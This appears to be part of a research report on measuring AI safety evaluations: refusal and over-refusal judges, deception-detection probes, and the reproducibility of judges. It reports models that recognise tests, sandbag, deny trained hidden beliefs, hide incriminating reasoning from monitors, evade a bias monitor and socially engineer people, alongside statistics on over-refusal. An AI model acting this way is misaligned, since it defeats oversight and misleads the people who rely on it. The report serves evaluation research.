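StrongREJECT, the judge that filtered the responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checks for refusal before it scores anything else. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed it because many jailbreaks that avoid a refusal produce useless answers. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal (1) or not (0), then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

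score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If a response doesn't refuse and is rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing, its score is (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. A refusal always scores 0.

Souly and colleagues compared automated jailbreak scores with 1,361 human ratings, each the median of five people's ratings. Counting every response without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. Mu thinks StrongREJECT also did well in the 2026 comparison partly because it separates refusal from the quality of the answer.

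The gate depends on what counts as refusing. In the instructions that Nguyen and colleagues used, the judge marks whether the model "explicitly" refused. If the judge takes that word literally, "I can't give away endings, but it was the gardener" scores 0, although it reveals the ending. "Finding out is half the fun" passes the gate because it isn't an explicit refusal, and if a detailed description of the author's other novels follows, the response could earn 4 on both ratings and a score of 0.75. The judge is also told to consider how well the response answers the question, which may prevent this, but neither rating measures whether the specific and convincing content is the forbidden content.

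### Over-refusal tests

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. XSTest (2023) therefore has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?", as well as 200 unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues scored the same responses by hand, by phrase matching and with GPT-4 as judge.

| Chatbot and prompts | By hand, full refusals | By hand, full and partial | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as judge, full and partial |
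|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original instructions, safe prompts | 38.0% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4, safe prompts | 6.4% | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Mistral with safety instructions, unsafe prompts | 87.5% | 96.5% | 67.0% | 68.5% |

All the methods ranked the chatbots in much the same order. But phrase matching gave a rate between the two human figures for Llama 2, above both for GPT-4 and below both for Mistral, so no single correction would work for all three.

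XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) reported in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts properly. Their replacement has 80,000 prompts, which a language model wrote by turning harmful requests into harmless ones. They used phrase matching to identify refusals across the full set, after finding that its results differed from GPT-4's by only 1.2% and 2.4% on samples from two models.

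Newer models are mostly tested on a subset called Hard-1K, about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Three language models voted on whether each prompt was safe, and Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that passed could still be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be up to about 1,440 prompts, more than all of Hard-1K. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so selecting prompts that models had refused may have brought some harmful ones into Hard-1K. Unless a further check removed them, some of the "over-refusals" on Hard-1K are correct refusals.

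No single test has replaced these two. Papers from 2026 still use XSTest, and Hu reused its prompts to test content moderators, which flag prompts rather than refuse them. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues took another approach, using sets of three biology prompts that describe the same task with a benign, borderline or dual-use target (one with both legitimate and dangerous uses).

### When models stop refusing outright

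In August 2025, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, described how OpenAI had changed its safety training for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. The new training rewards the content of the answer instead:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1, and helpfulness includes offering safe alternatives. Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness, while a response that declines, explains why and suggests something else scores 0.7, and both score 1 for safety. Multiplying the factors gives rewards of 0.1 and 0.7, so the model learns to avoid bare refusals even when it must not comply.

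OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On malicious prompts, the new version's safe responses were more helpful by an average of more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal gets 1. Safety stayed about the same. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the old version. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

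A refusal classifier can become badly inaccurate after such a change, even if the classifier itself stays the same. Suppose an old model receives 1,000 harmful requests, gives 900 bare refusals and complies with 100. A phrase list catches 95% of bare refusals and has no false alarms, so it flags 85.5% of the responses. Dividing by its 95% sensitivity gives the correct refusal rate of 90%. A new model also complies with 100 requests, but it gives only 200 bare refusals and redirects the user in the other 700 cases, usually without a stock phrase. If the list catches 10% of the redirections, it flags 190 + 70 = 260 responses, or 26%. The same correction now gives a refusal rate of 27%, although the new model withheld the harmful content as often as the old one.

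Here the behaviour being measured has changed, whereas metrologists use "drift" for a gradual change in the instrument's own readings. Rechecking the list on the old responses would therefore not reveal the change. The old calibration set is no longer commutable with the responses the list is used on, meaning that results on one no longer carry over to the other, and only labelling new responses would show this.

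*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) gave 100 unsafe prompts to several models and used a small language model to classify each response as refusing, hedging or engaging. Anthropic's models got low refusal rates because they often directed users to support services. These responses did not comply with the harmful requests, but the classifier counted them as engaging. Someone who saw only the rates could have wrongly concluded that the models had become less safe.

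### The same answers, scored differently

Weidener and colleagues gave 141 biology prompts to 19 models, five times each. A panel of judge models sorted the responses into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no proper response. Direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of all responses. Including responses without proper content raises the share to 31.5%, and also including partial compliance, about 16% of responses, raises it to 47.3%.

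The paper's methods section defines the main refusal rate as direct refusals plus responses without proper content, while its results use direct plus indirect refusals. The two rates differ by about 0.2 points overall, but the choice matters for some models. The table gives rates for the dual-use prompts.

| Model | Direct refusal or no proper response | Direct or indirect refusal | Anything short of full compliance |
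|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 31% | 42% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 17% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 0% | 41% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro refuses either 9% or 84% of the time, depending on how refusal is defined. The definition makes no difference for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5, which came after OpenAI's change in training, still mostly refused directly.

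Weidener and colleagues report that the models' overall ranking hardly depends on whether partial compliance counts as refusal (the rank correlation is 0.997). It matters more on the dual-use prompts alone, where DeepSeek R1 moves from last place to eleventh. Counting partial compliance as refusal has a drawback, because only about a third of the partial answers from the nine models that gave them most often cited a safety concern. In the rest, the model may have hedged because it wasn't sure of the science.

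Comparisons between training methods are just as sensitive to whether partial refusals count. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compares its own method with ordinary fine-tuning on Hard-1K. The model trained with its method fully refused 30.1% of the prompts, against 39.9% for the fine-tuned model, a clear improvement. With partial refusals included, the rates are 39.8% and 40.9%. With about 1,000 prompts, a one-point difference is well within sampling error.

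The standard formulas treat partial answers in opposite ways. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses two over-refusal tests, FalseReject and XSTest. FalseReject counts a safe partial answer to a harmless prompt as a success, while the XSTest formula counts a partial refusal as an error. If a model answers 70 of 100 harmless prompts fully, 20 partially and 10 not at all, its failure rate is 10% under the FalseReject rule and 30% under the XSTest rule.

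### Which definition to calibrate against

The phrase definition is by far the easiest to calibrate and trace because, as with a hardness scale, the published procedure defines what is being measured. But the definition is a poor basis for safety decisions, because a model can apologise and then give dangerous instructions, or withhold them without apologising.

Withholding is the best of the three definitions for a refusal judge used to inform such decisions. People can label it, judges can agree well with those labels, and the definition still works when models change how they decline. For traceability, each request would need a written note of what the response must not contain, so that annotators elsewhere could apply the same standard. A judge would still need new labels whenever models start responding in a new way.

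Those notes are easy to write for the murderer's name but hard for most real requests. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of the methods car thieves use but forbids details that would make a theft materially easier. If a response describes three methods in general terms and adds one practical tip, annotators have to decide whether the tip is enough. That means judging harm again, which brings back the same disagreements, so refusal is a clearer concept than harm mainly for responses that nobody would argue about.

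Whether a model withholds forbidden content also doesn't show how good its help is. Declining only the harmful part of a request is closest to what developers now want, but it combines two judgements, and a single rate doesn't show which one failed. Developers would do better to measure separately how often harmful requests get the forbidden content and how often harmless requests get a useful answer. The second rate can't be worked out from refusals. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged how three versions of a small model, each trained differently, responded to 200 harmless prompts. The best version refused 9% of the prompts, but only 78.5% of its responses were useful, so about one in eight neither refused nor helped.

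## Deception detectors: an instrument without trusted reference examples

A reader can tell from a chatbot's response whether it gives away the murderer's name, but not whether it is deceptive, because deception also depends on what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. A model trying to deceive its developers could write exactly what an honest model would write. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of deception in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

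### From activations to a score

A deception probe uses learned weights and a constant to turn the activations for each token (a word or part of a word) in a response into a score between 0 and 1. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used way of finding the weights, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps.

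Researchers start with simple facts, such as the blue whale being the largest mammal. They enter each fact twice as the model's own response, once after instructing the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after instructing it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The response is identical both times, so any difference in the activations comes from the instruction. The researchers discard the last five tokens, which determine whether the sentence is true or false, and then fit weights to predict which instruction the model received.

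A real probe uses thousands of activations per token, but a simplified one might use two, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. If a token's activations are 1.2 and 0.4, the sum is 2 × 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the token's score is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82. If the response has only one other token, which scores 0.40, the response's average score is 0.61, which the researchers compare with a threshold.

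The threshold is set so that the probe flags 1% of responses to ordinary requests. This fixes the false alarm rate on ordinary text and needs no deceptive examples. To measure sensitivity, however, researchers need responses that they have good grounds to call deceptive.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a sensitivity of at least 96% at a false alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute and could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary responses, instead of first averaging the scores within each response. With the correct threshold, sensitivity on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold was too low, so the real false alarm rate was probably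 above 1%.

Anyone with the code can correct that kind of error. Errors in the reference labels are harder to find, because there is no agreed way to establish that a model was deceiving.

### Belief and intent

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. Most of this research uses "lying" to mean only stating something one believes to be false. If a chatbot tells a visitor that a museum is open on Mondays when it is closed, the chatbot is lying in this sense only if it believes the museum is closed.

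| What the chatbot believes | Why it says "open" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The museum is open | To inform the visitor | Honest mistake |
| The museum is closed | Its training tied this answer to a trigger word | A lie on some definitions, but not strategic deception |
| The museum is closed | It is playing a character in a story | Disputed |
| The museum is closed | To keep the visitor away from a rival museum | Strategic deception |

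The text is the same in all four rows. Deception doesn't require a false statement. "The museum is usually open on Mondays" could be true and still mislead someone who asks on a public holiday. People who disagree about whether a response is harmful have at least seen the response, but the facts that determine whether a response is deceptive are missing from its text.

It is unclear whether a language model has beliefs. Smith and colleagues hold that a model has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. An agent acts on its beliefs and desires, so someone who knows its desires and sees its actions can often infer what it believes. Biologists can do this with animals because they can reasonably assume that an animal wants food and safety. But nobody knows what a language model wants, if anything, and in an ordinary chat its only actions are the statements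 whose honesty is in doubt.

### Three ways to mislabel an example

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They consider this the main obstacle to progress, ahead of detector design.

Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the more likely explanation. Smith and colleagues give a similar example of a model trained to assess loan applications. The model was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The model may have planned this,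 or training may have given it a habit of wording. To find out, researchers have to change the information available to the model about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes.

The model may also be playing a part. MASK, a public test of honesty, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but described its posture and steady voice as a novelist would. Under MASK's rule, the answer is dishonest because it contradicts the prompt. But Gemini may have treated the prompt as an invitation to write fiction, in which case it was not trying to deceive anyone.

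Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK, and from a control set written by real developers, were likely to occur in real use. Newer and larger models found most of the MASK prompts implausible but accepted far more of the control prompts. Asking about realism may itself make a model suspicious. When asked the less leading question of what job the prompt's author most likely had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts but rarely for the control prompts.

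Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When the team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this claim under questioning and dropped it only when faced with strong contrary evidence or prompts resembling a jailbreak. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the prompt changed its belief, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but a researcher who had first asked the model its name without the prompt would have labelled the statement a lie.

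### Ways round the problem

The task is simpler if the detector looks for statements the model believes to be false and ignores the model's intent. Examples of such statements are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and role-play remains ambiguous. The detector would also miss partial truths, unless follow-up questions forced the model to state a plain falsehood.

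Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label "deceptive" is rarely in doubt, and Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. But a set of examples labelled this way counts a deceptive answer as honest whenever the model didn't write down its intent. A detector could then score perfectly on the set by recognising words about deceiving, and still fail to detect deception by a model that kept its plan out of its written reasoning.

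Developers can also train a model to lie about a known fact, but training shapes what the model does, so someone still has to check whether it came to hold the intended belief. Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents that act in realistic settings, because an action can contradict a statement. However, such cases have more possible explanations, and in November 2025 it seemed quite possible that no model yet deceived strategically on its own. Stronger candidates have appeared since. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident report in which AI models used social engineering on real people. Labeling even this as deception depends on whether the models believed those people were real.

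Detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody can test it without trusted examples, and a developer would need evidence that a probe works on strategic lies before halting a product because of its reading.

### Reference sets and their labels

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt at a broad reference set. It covers six scenarios in which either a prompt or training leads the model to lie. On many of them, existing detectors had a balanced accuracy near 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 50% is chance and corresponds to a Youden's J of zero.

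Some of those errors may come from wrong labels. In one scenario, the model answers a multiple-choice question about dangerous science after the user says that a correct answer will help build a weapon. The benchmark labels a wrong answer here as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly in neutral contexts. If the answer key is wrong, a truthful answer can be labelled a lie. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety refusals check the dataset the questions came from, and it disagreed with the answer key on about 30% of the questions. For the responses of Llama 3.3 70B, it disagreed with the key in 13% of the cases labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If every one of these disagreements reversed the label, a perfect detector would have a measured balanced accuracy of (0.87 + 0.66) / 2, or 76.5%. The checking model also makes mistakes, so the real limit could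 be higher.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Llama 3.3 70B, a common starting point for such models, also seems poor at reporting its own behaviour. When asked about four hidden behaviours it had never learned, it falsely admitted to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

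The team then trained 13 test models of their own. They wrote instructions for each hidden behaviour, collected responses from a model that followed them, and trained the model on those responses with the instructions removed. One model, for example, treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets mathematics questions wrong if they are asked in English.

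To check the beliefs, they kept only responses in which the written reasoning showed the belief, such as a note that the user is female followed by a denial. They also set new tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it. For example, a model translating "I went to the bakery" into French has to choose between *allé* and *allée* according to the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on their trained belief in 60% of such tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. An earlier public model that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time. In 94% of responses to new mathematics questions, the underperforming models wrote about holding back.

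The table compares three detectors on these models and on prompted lies, where a system prompt led an ordinary model to answer quiz questions falsely. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
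|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe's scores still contain some information about trained lies (AUROC 0.75), but applying the threshold discards almost all of it. A lower threshold would help, but choosing one requires a sample of reliably labeled trained lies, which a developer who suspects an unknown lie doesn't have.

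The choice of reference set also changes what a developer can conclude when the probe does not flag a response. Suppose the developer estimates a 20% chance that a model is hiding a goal, asks it once, and the probe does not flag its denial. With a specificity of 0.99, a balanced accuracy of 0.85 implies a sensitivity of 0.71, and the probability of a hidden goal falls to about 7%. A balanced accuracy of 0.52 implies a sensitivity of 0.05, and the probability falls only to 19%. A certificate based on prompted lies would therefore make an unflagged denial look far more reassuring than it is.

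A language model that judged the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that this result partly comes from their procedure, which kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. Any verified reference set has this problem, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a way of detecting the lie. The set therefore contains only lies that some method can already detect.

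Early users of thermometers faced a similar circular problem, and they made progress partly by comparing instruments that worked in different ways. The translation test allows this kind of comparison because it doesn't depend on the model describing its belief. However, it covers only the gender models, and a model can treat a user as female without that belief being active when it denies knowing the user's gender.

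### What the probes respond to

A probe trained on two instructions may learn something specific to those instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

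They interpret this as evidence that probes detect the intent to deceive, whatever the subject. It also means the wording of the instructions largely determines what the probe measures. With Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' wording, the AUROC ranged from 0.984 on one dataset to 0.374 on another, where the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote separate instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion and concealment. Choosing the best of these probes for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but this overstates the method's performance because the probes were chosen after seeing the results. In a fairer test on artificial examples of each kind, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. Using the single probe that performed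 best overall on a few validation sets raised the average only to 0.721. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it, which amounts to defining the measurand more narrowly.

In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a prompt told the model to act as Boeing's spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The original probe flagged the model's answer about Boeing's software problems, even though the answer was truthful. They suspect the probe had learned to react when a model tells the truth in a situation that calls for a lie.

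In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) shows why such a confusion can survive every check on the training data. In a simple game, the model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it correctly to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

The labels for the truth and the labels for the prescribed answer are identical on the ally's rows, so if researchers train a probe only on those rows, nothing in the data shows which set it has learned. The two sets are opposites on the rival's rows, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth there must have an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

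Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it deceived the rival every time. At the model's last layer, the probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations, using the same activations, had an AUROC of 1.000. The activations still encoded the true bit, so the near-zero score does not show that the model had learned to hide it.

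The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe may have found a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. The remedy also needs labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, and developers don't have these for a model they have not yet caught deceiving anyone.

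Retraining a probe for each new prompt can also create false differences between prompts. Jayabahu tested 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive on one unchanged Llama model. On one wording, a newly trained probe and an older, fixed probe were both perfect on ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the new probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the fixed probe's was 0.986. The fixed probe never fell below 0.875 on any wording. Someone who saw only the retrained probes' results would have concluded that the wording had transformed how the model represents the truth internally.

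Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes for such confusions. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from an ordinary assistant and half from characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For the harder version of the test, they placed the true and the false answer after the same character's instructions, so a probe could not use the instructions to tell them apart. They also built sets in which the true answer breaks a formatting rule. For example, if the model must answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, the true answer is "(13)" and the false one is "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means the probe ranked every true answer above every false one.

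| Probe | Assistant against character | Both answers under the character | True answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-playing scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

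The last column is strong evidence that several probes respond to whether the model followed instructions. Metrologists would call obedience an influence quantity, which is something other than the measurand that changes the reading. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on questions where the instructions demanded a false answer, so its perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising. Its result under the characters is more informative because its training data included no characters. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the team's tests for specific confusions, including the bracket test, but its AUROC under the characters was only 0.171.

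Whether the middle column shows a fault depends on the definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant. They establish this default belief by asking each question five times under neutral instructions. Under that rule, a flat-earther character who calls the Earth flat is lying. If the rule used the character's beliefs instead, the lie would be to call it round, and a low AUROC from a probe based on the question "did you lie?" could be correct. The default-belief rule is repeatable in the way a hardness scale is, so another laboratory can follow the procedure and get comparable labels. It also catches false statements that could mislead users, whatever their cause. But it does not consider intent, so a probe validated this way should not be certified for detecting strategic deception.

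### Lies that experimenters can check

Research on human lies has the advantage that experimenters can sometimes check a participant's statement against a known event, such as a mock crime the participant took part in. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect human lies with software that analyses the text of statements. It combined results from 3,653 classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%, where chance is 50%. Newer language models had not raised the average much.

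Only 12.5% of the research reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements that someone could fully verify. In 38%, the largest group, experimenters told participants to lie or tell the truth and relied on them to comply. After allowing for other differences between the studies, accuracy was 5.7 points higher with these unverified labels than with verified ones, and 5.2 points lower when researchers inferred deception from plausible evidence such as court decisions. For labels based on weaker evidence, such as a reader's impression, the estimated drop was 69 points. Loconte and colleagues advise caution about that figure, which is not credible as an effect of the labels alone because nearly all such data came from one kind of source.

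Instructed lies may be detected more accurately because the instruction separates lies from truths more cleanly than real life does. Prompted lies from language models may be easier to detect for the same reason. The human studies don't prove this, but they show that measured accuracy can move by several points in either direction depending on how researchers establish the truth. A detector's certificate should therefore name the labeling method as well as the dataset.

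### When the system recognises the test

Steel has the same hardness whether or not anyone is testing it. Few physical systems behave differently under test, but Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Smith and colleagues' results on MASK suggest that capable language models can often recognise a test from the wording of a prompt.

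If a model can recognise tests, the results can be misleading even when the deception detector is perfect. Suppose a model lies in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and never lies when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of test conversations, the detector will correctly find lies in 2% of all test conversations. Researchers might try to correct for this by dropping conversations in which the model's written reasoning mentions being tested. If that removes 40% of the test conversations, the rate among the rest is 2% / 0.6, or 3.3%, still only a third of the rate in real use. To correct the rate fully, they would need to know how often the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

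OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story, and reports that it increased across alignment tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, and it can occur in real use as well as in tests. OpenAI also warns that it may not remain visible in the written reasoning. In a September revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that result alongside the evidence of test awareness.

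The news outlet Transformer describes GPT-6 Astra as highly aware of when it is being evaluated, so it may only be pretending to behave well in OpenAI's tests. Transformer also reports that, according to OpenAI, the model is much harder to monitor than earlier ones and can manipulate its written reasoning to hide incriminating information. OpenAI's findings about evading monitors came largely from tests that told the model to evade them. Such tests show what the model can do, but it could evade monitors much less often in ordinary use.

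A capable model could also recognize that a detector is being tested and change how it lies. Cooney and colleagues describe how a model might lie clumsily while researchers validate a detector and more subtly afterwards. The measured sensitivity would then be too high, and adding more test conversations would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Cooney and colleagues know of no direct study of this problem for lie detectors. They suggest training test models to evade a detector, since it is easy to score whether a lie escaped detection. Researchers would still have to show that the model was lying.

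Reading a model's activations may help when its written reasoning is no longer reliable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A close reconstruction shows that the words carry information about the activation. But developers still need independently verified cases to learn how often a description that mentions hiding a goal is right.

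## Repeat runs, new judge versions and comparisons between institutes

The corrected harm rate of 8.75% ± 3.1 points came from one run of one judge by one developer. It could change if the developer repeats the run, switches to a newer version of the judge or asks a government institute to do the test. The ±3.1 points cover sampling error, but not differences between judges or laboratories. Factories and national metrology institutes have routine ways of measuring such differences.

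### Gauge studies

Metrologists distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same people measure the same thing with the same instrument within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the people, the instrument or the place changes.

Factories estimate repeatability and reproducibility with a gauge R&R study, in which several operators each measure the same parts several times. The scatter in one operator's readings of one part gives the repeatability, and the differences between operators' averages give the reproducibility. The rest of the variation is real variation between parts. If the repeat readings have a standard deviation of 0.04 mm and the operators' averages have one of 0.03 mm, the measuring process has a standard deviation of √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05 mm. A measured difference of 0.02 mm between two parts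 could then easily be due to measurement error.

With a judge, the responses take the place of the parts, and different judge models or wordings of the instructions take the place of the operators. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) does this for tests that compare AI systems. With *n_i* test items, *n_j* judges and *n_r* runs, the error variance of a system's score is:

σ² = σ²_si / *n_i* + σ²_sj / *n_j* + σ²_sij / (*n_i n_j*) + σ²_e / (*n_i n_j n_r*)

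The four terms cover items that happen to suit one system, judges that favour one system, judges that favour one system on particular items, and variation between runs. The table assumes standard deviations of 20, 2, 15 and 10 points for these terms, respectively. The smallest difference between two systems that the test can detect is about 1.96 × √(2σ²).

| Design | Smallest detectable difference |
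|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one judge, one run | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 items, one judge, three runs | 6.0 points |
| 10,000 items, one judge, one run | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 items, three judges, one run | 3.8 points |

Adding judges helps far more here than adding runs or items, because one judge's favouritism affects every item. Finding this out still requires repeat runs, because a single run cannot separate run-to-run scatter from a judge's reaction to particular answers.

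Scatter between repeat runs can matter when systems have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran one judge ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% intervals for the average scores were narrow compared with the full range between models, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

### The same request twice

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a judge 100 requests to rank ten candidates, then sent the same requests to the same model name at least 24 hours later. Only 78 of the 100 rankings were identical, and the researchers had decided in advance to require 99.

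Zhu and Zhang repeated the requests several times within a day and across two days. Typical agreement was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days. The readings scattered all the time, so an overnight change by the provider, which they had first suspected, does not explain the scatter. They found similar scatter at four providers and conclude that "a model name is not a frozen instrument". A likely cause is that shared servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch slightly changes how the computer rounds its calculations. Zhu and Zhang could not see inside the servers to confirm this.

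Running the model on a private server, with software designed to give the same result in any batch, helped only when the server was lightly used. Under heavy use, disagreement rose 8.4-fold.

Requiring all ten ranks to match exactly is a demanding test. In the same replays, the judge's first choice stayed the same 95% of the time, and 98.6% of pairs kept their order. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could have called the judge either unstable or nearly perfect. Zhu and Zhang also acknowledge that their tasks came close to a worst case. In an earlier part of the study, the model's probabilities typically moved by less than 0.01 between runs, but the closest two candidates usually differed by less than a billionth, so the rankings barely agreed, as would happen with steel blocks of equal hardness.

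A harm label should be steadier than a ranking, because it changes only when the score crosses the threshold. Suppose a judge changes its label on 2% of responses from one run to the next, equally often in each direction. In a set of 2,000 responses, about 40 labels change, but most of the changes cancel out, so the flag rate moves by only about √40 / 2,000, or 0.3 percentage points. The harm rate's uncertainty budget doesn't need an extra row for these random changes, because the sampling terms already include them. They matter more to individual users, because a guard model may block a message that it passed the day before.

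### Comparing an answer with itself

A light sensor produces a small current, called dark current, even in complete darkness. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) applied the term to judges that choose between two answers. They showed each judge two identical answers, where the only correct verdict is a tie, and pairs of different answers, one of which a benchmark labelled as better. A "strict" set of instructions told the judge to be more cautious about declaring a winner.

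| Judge and instructions | Preferred one of two identical answers | Chose the better of two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 of 102 | 89.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 of 102 | 86.8% |

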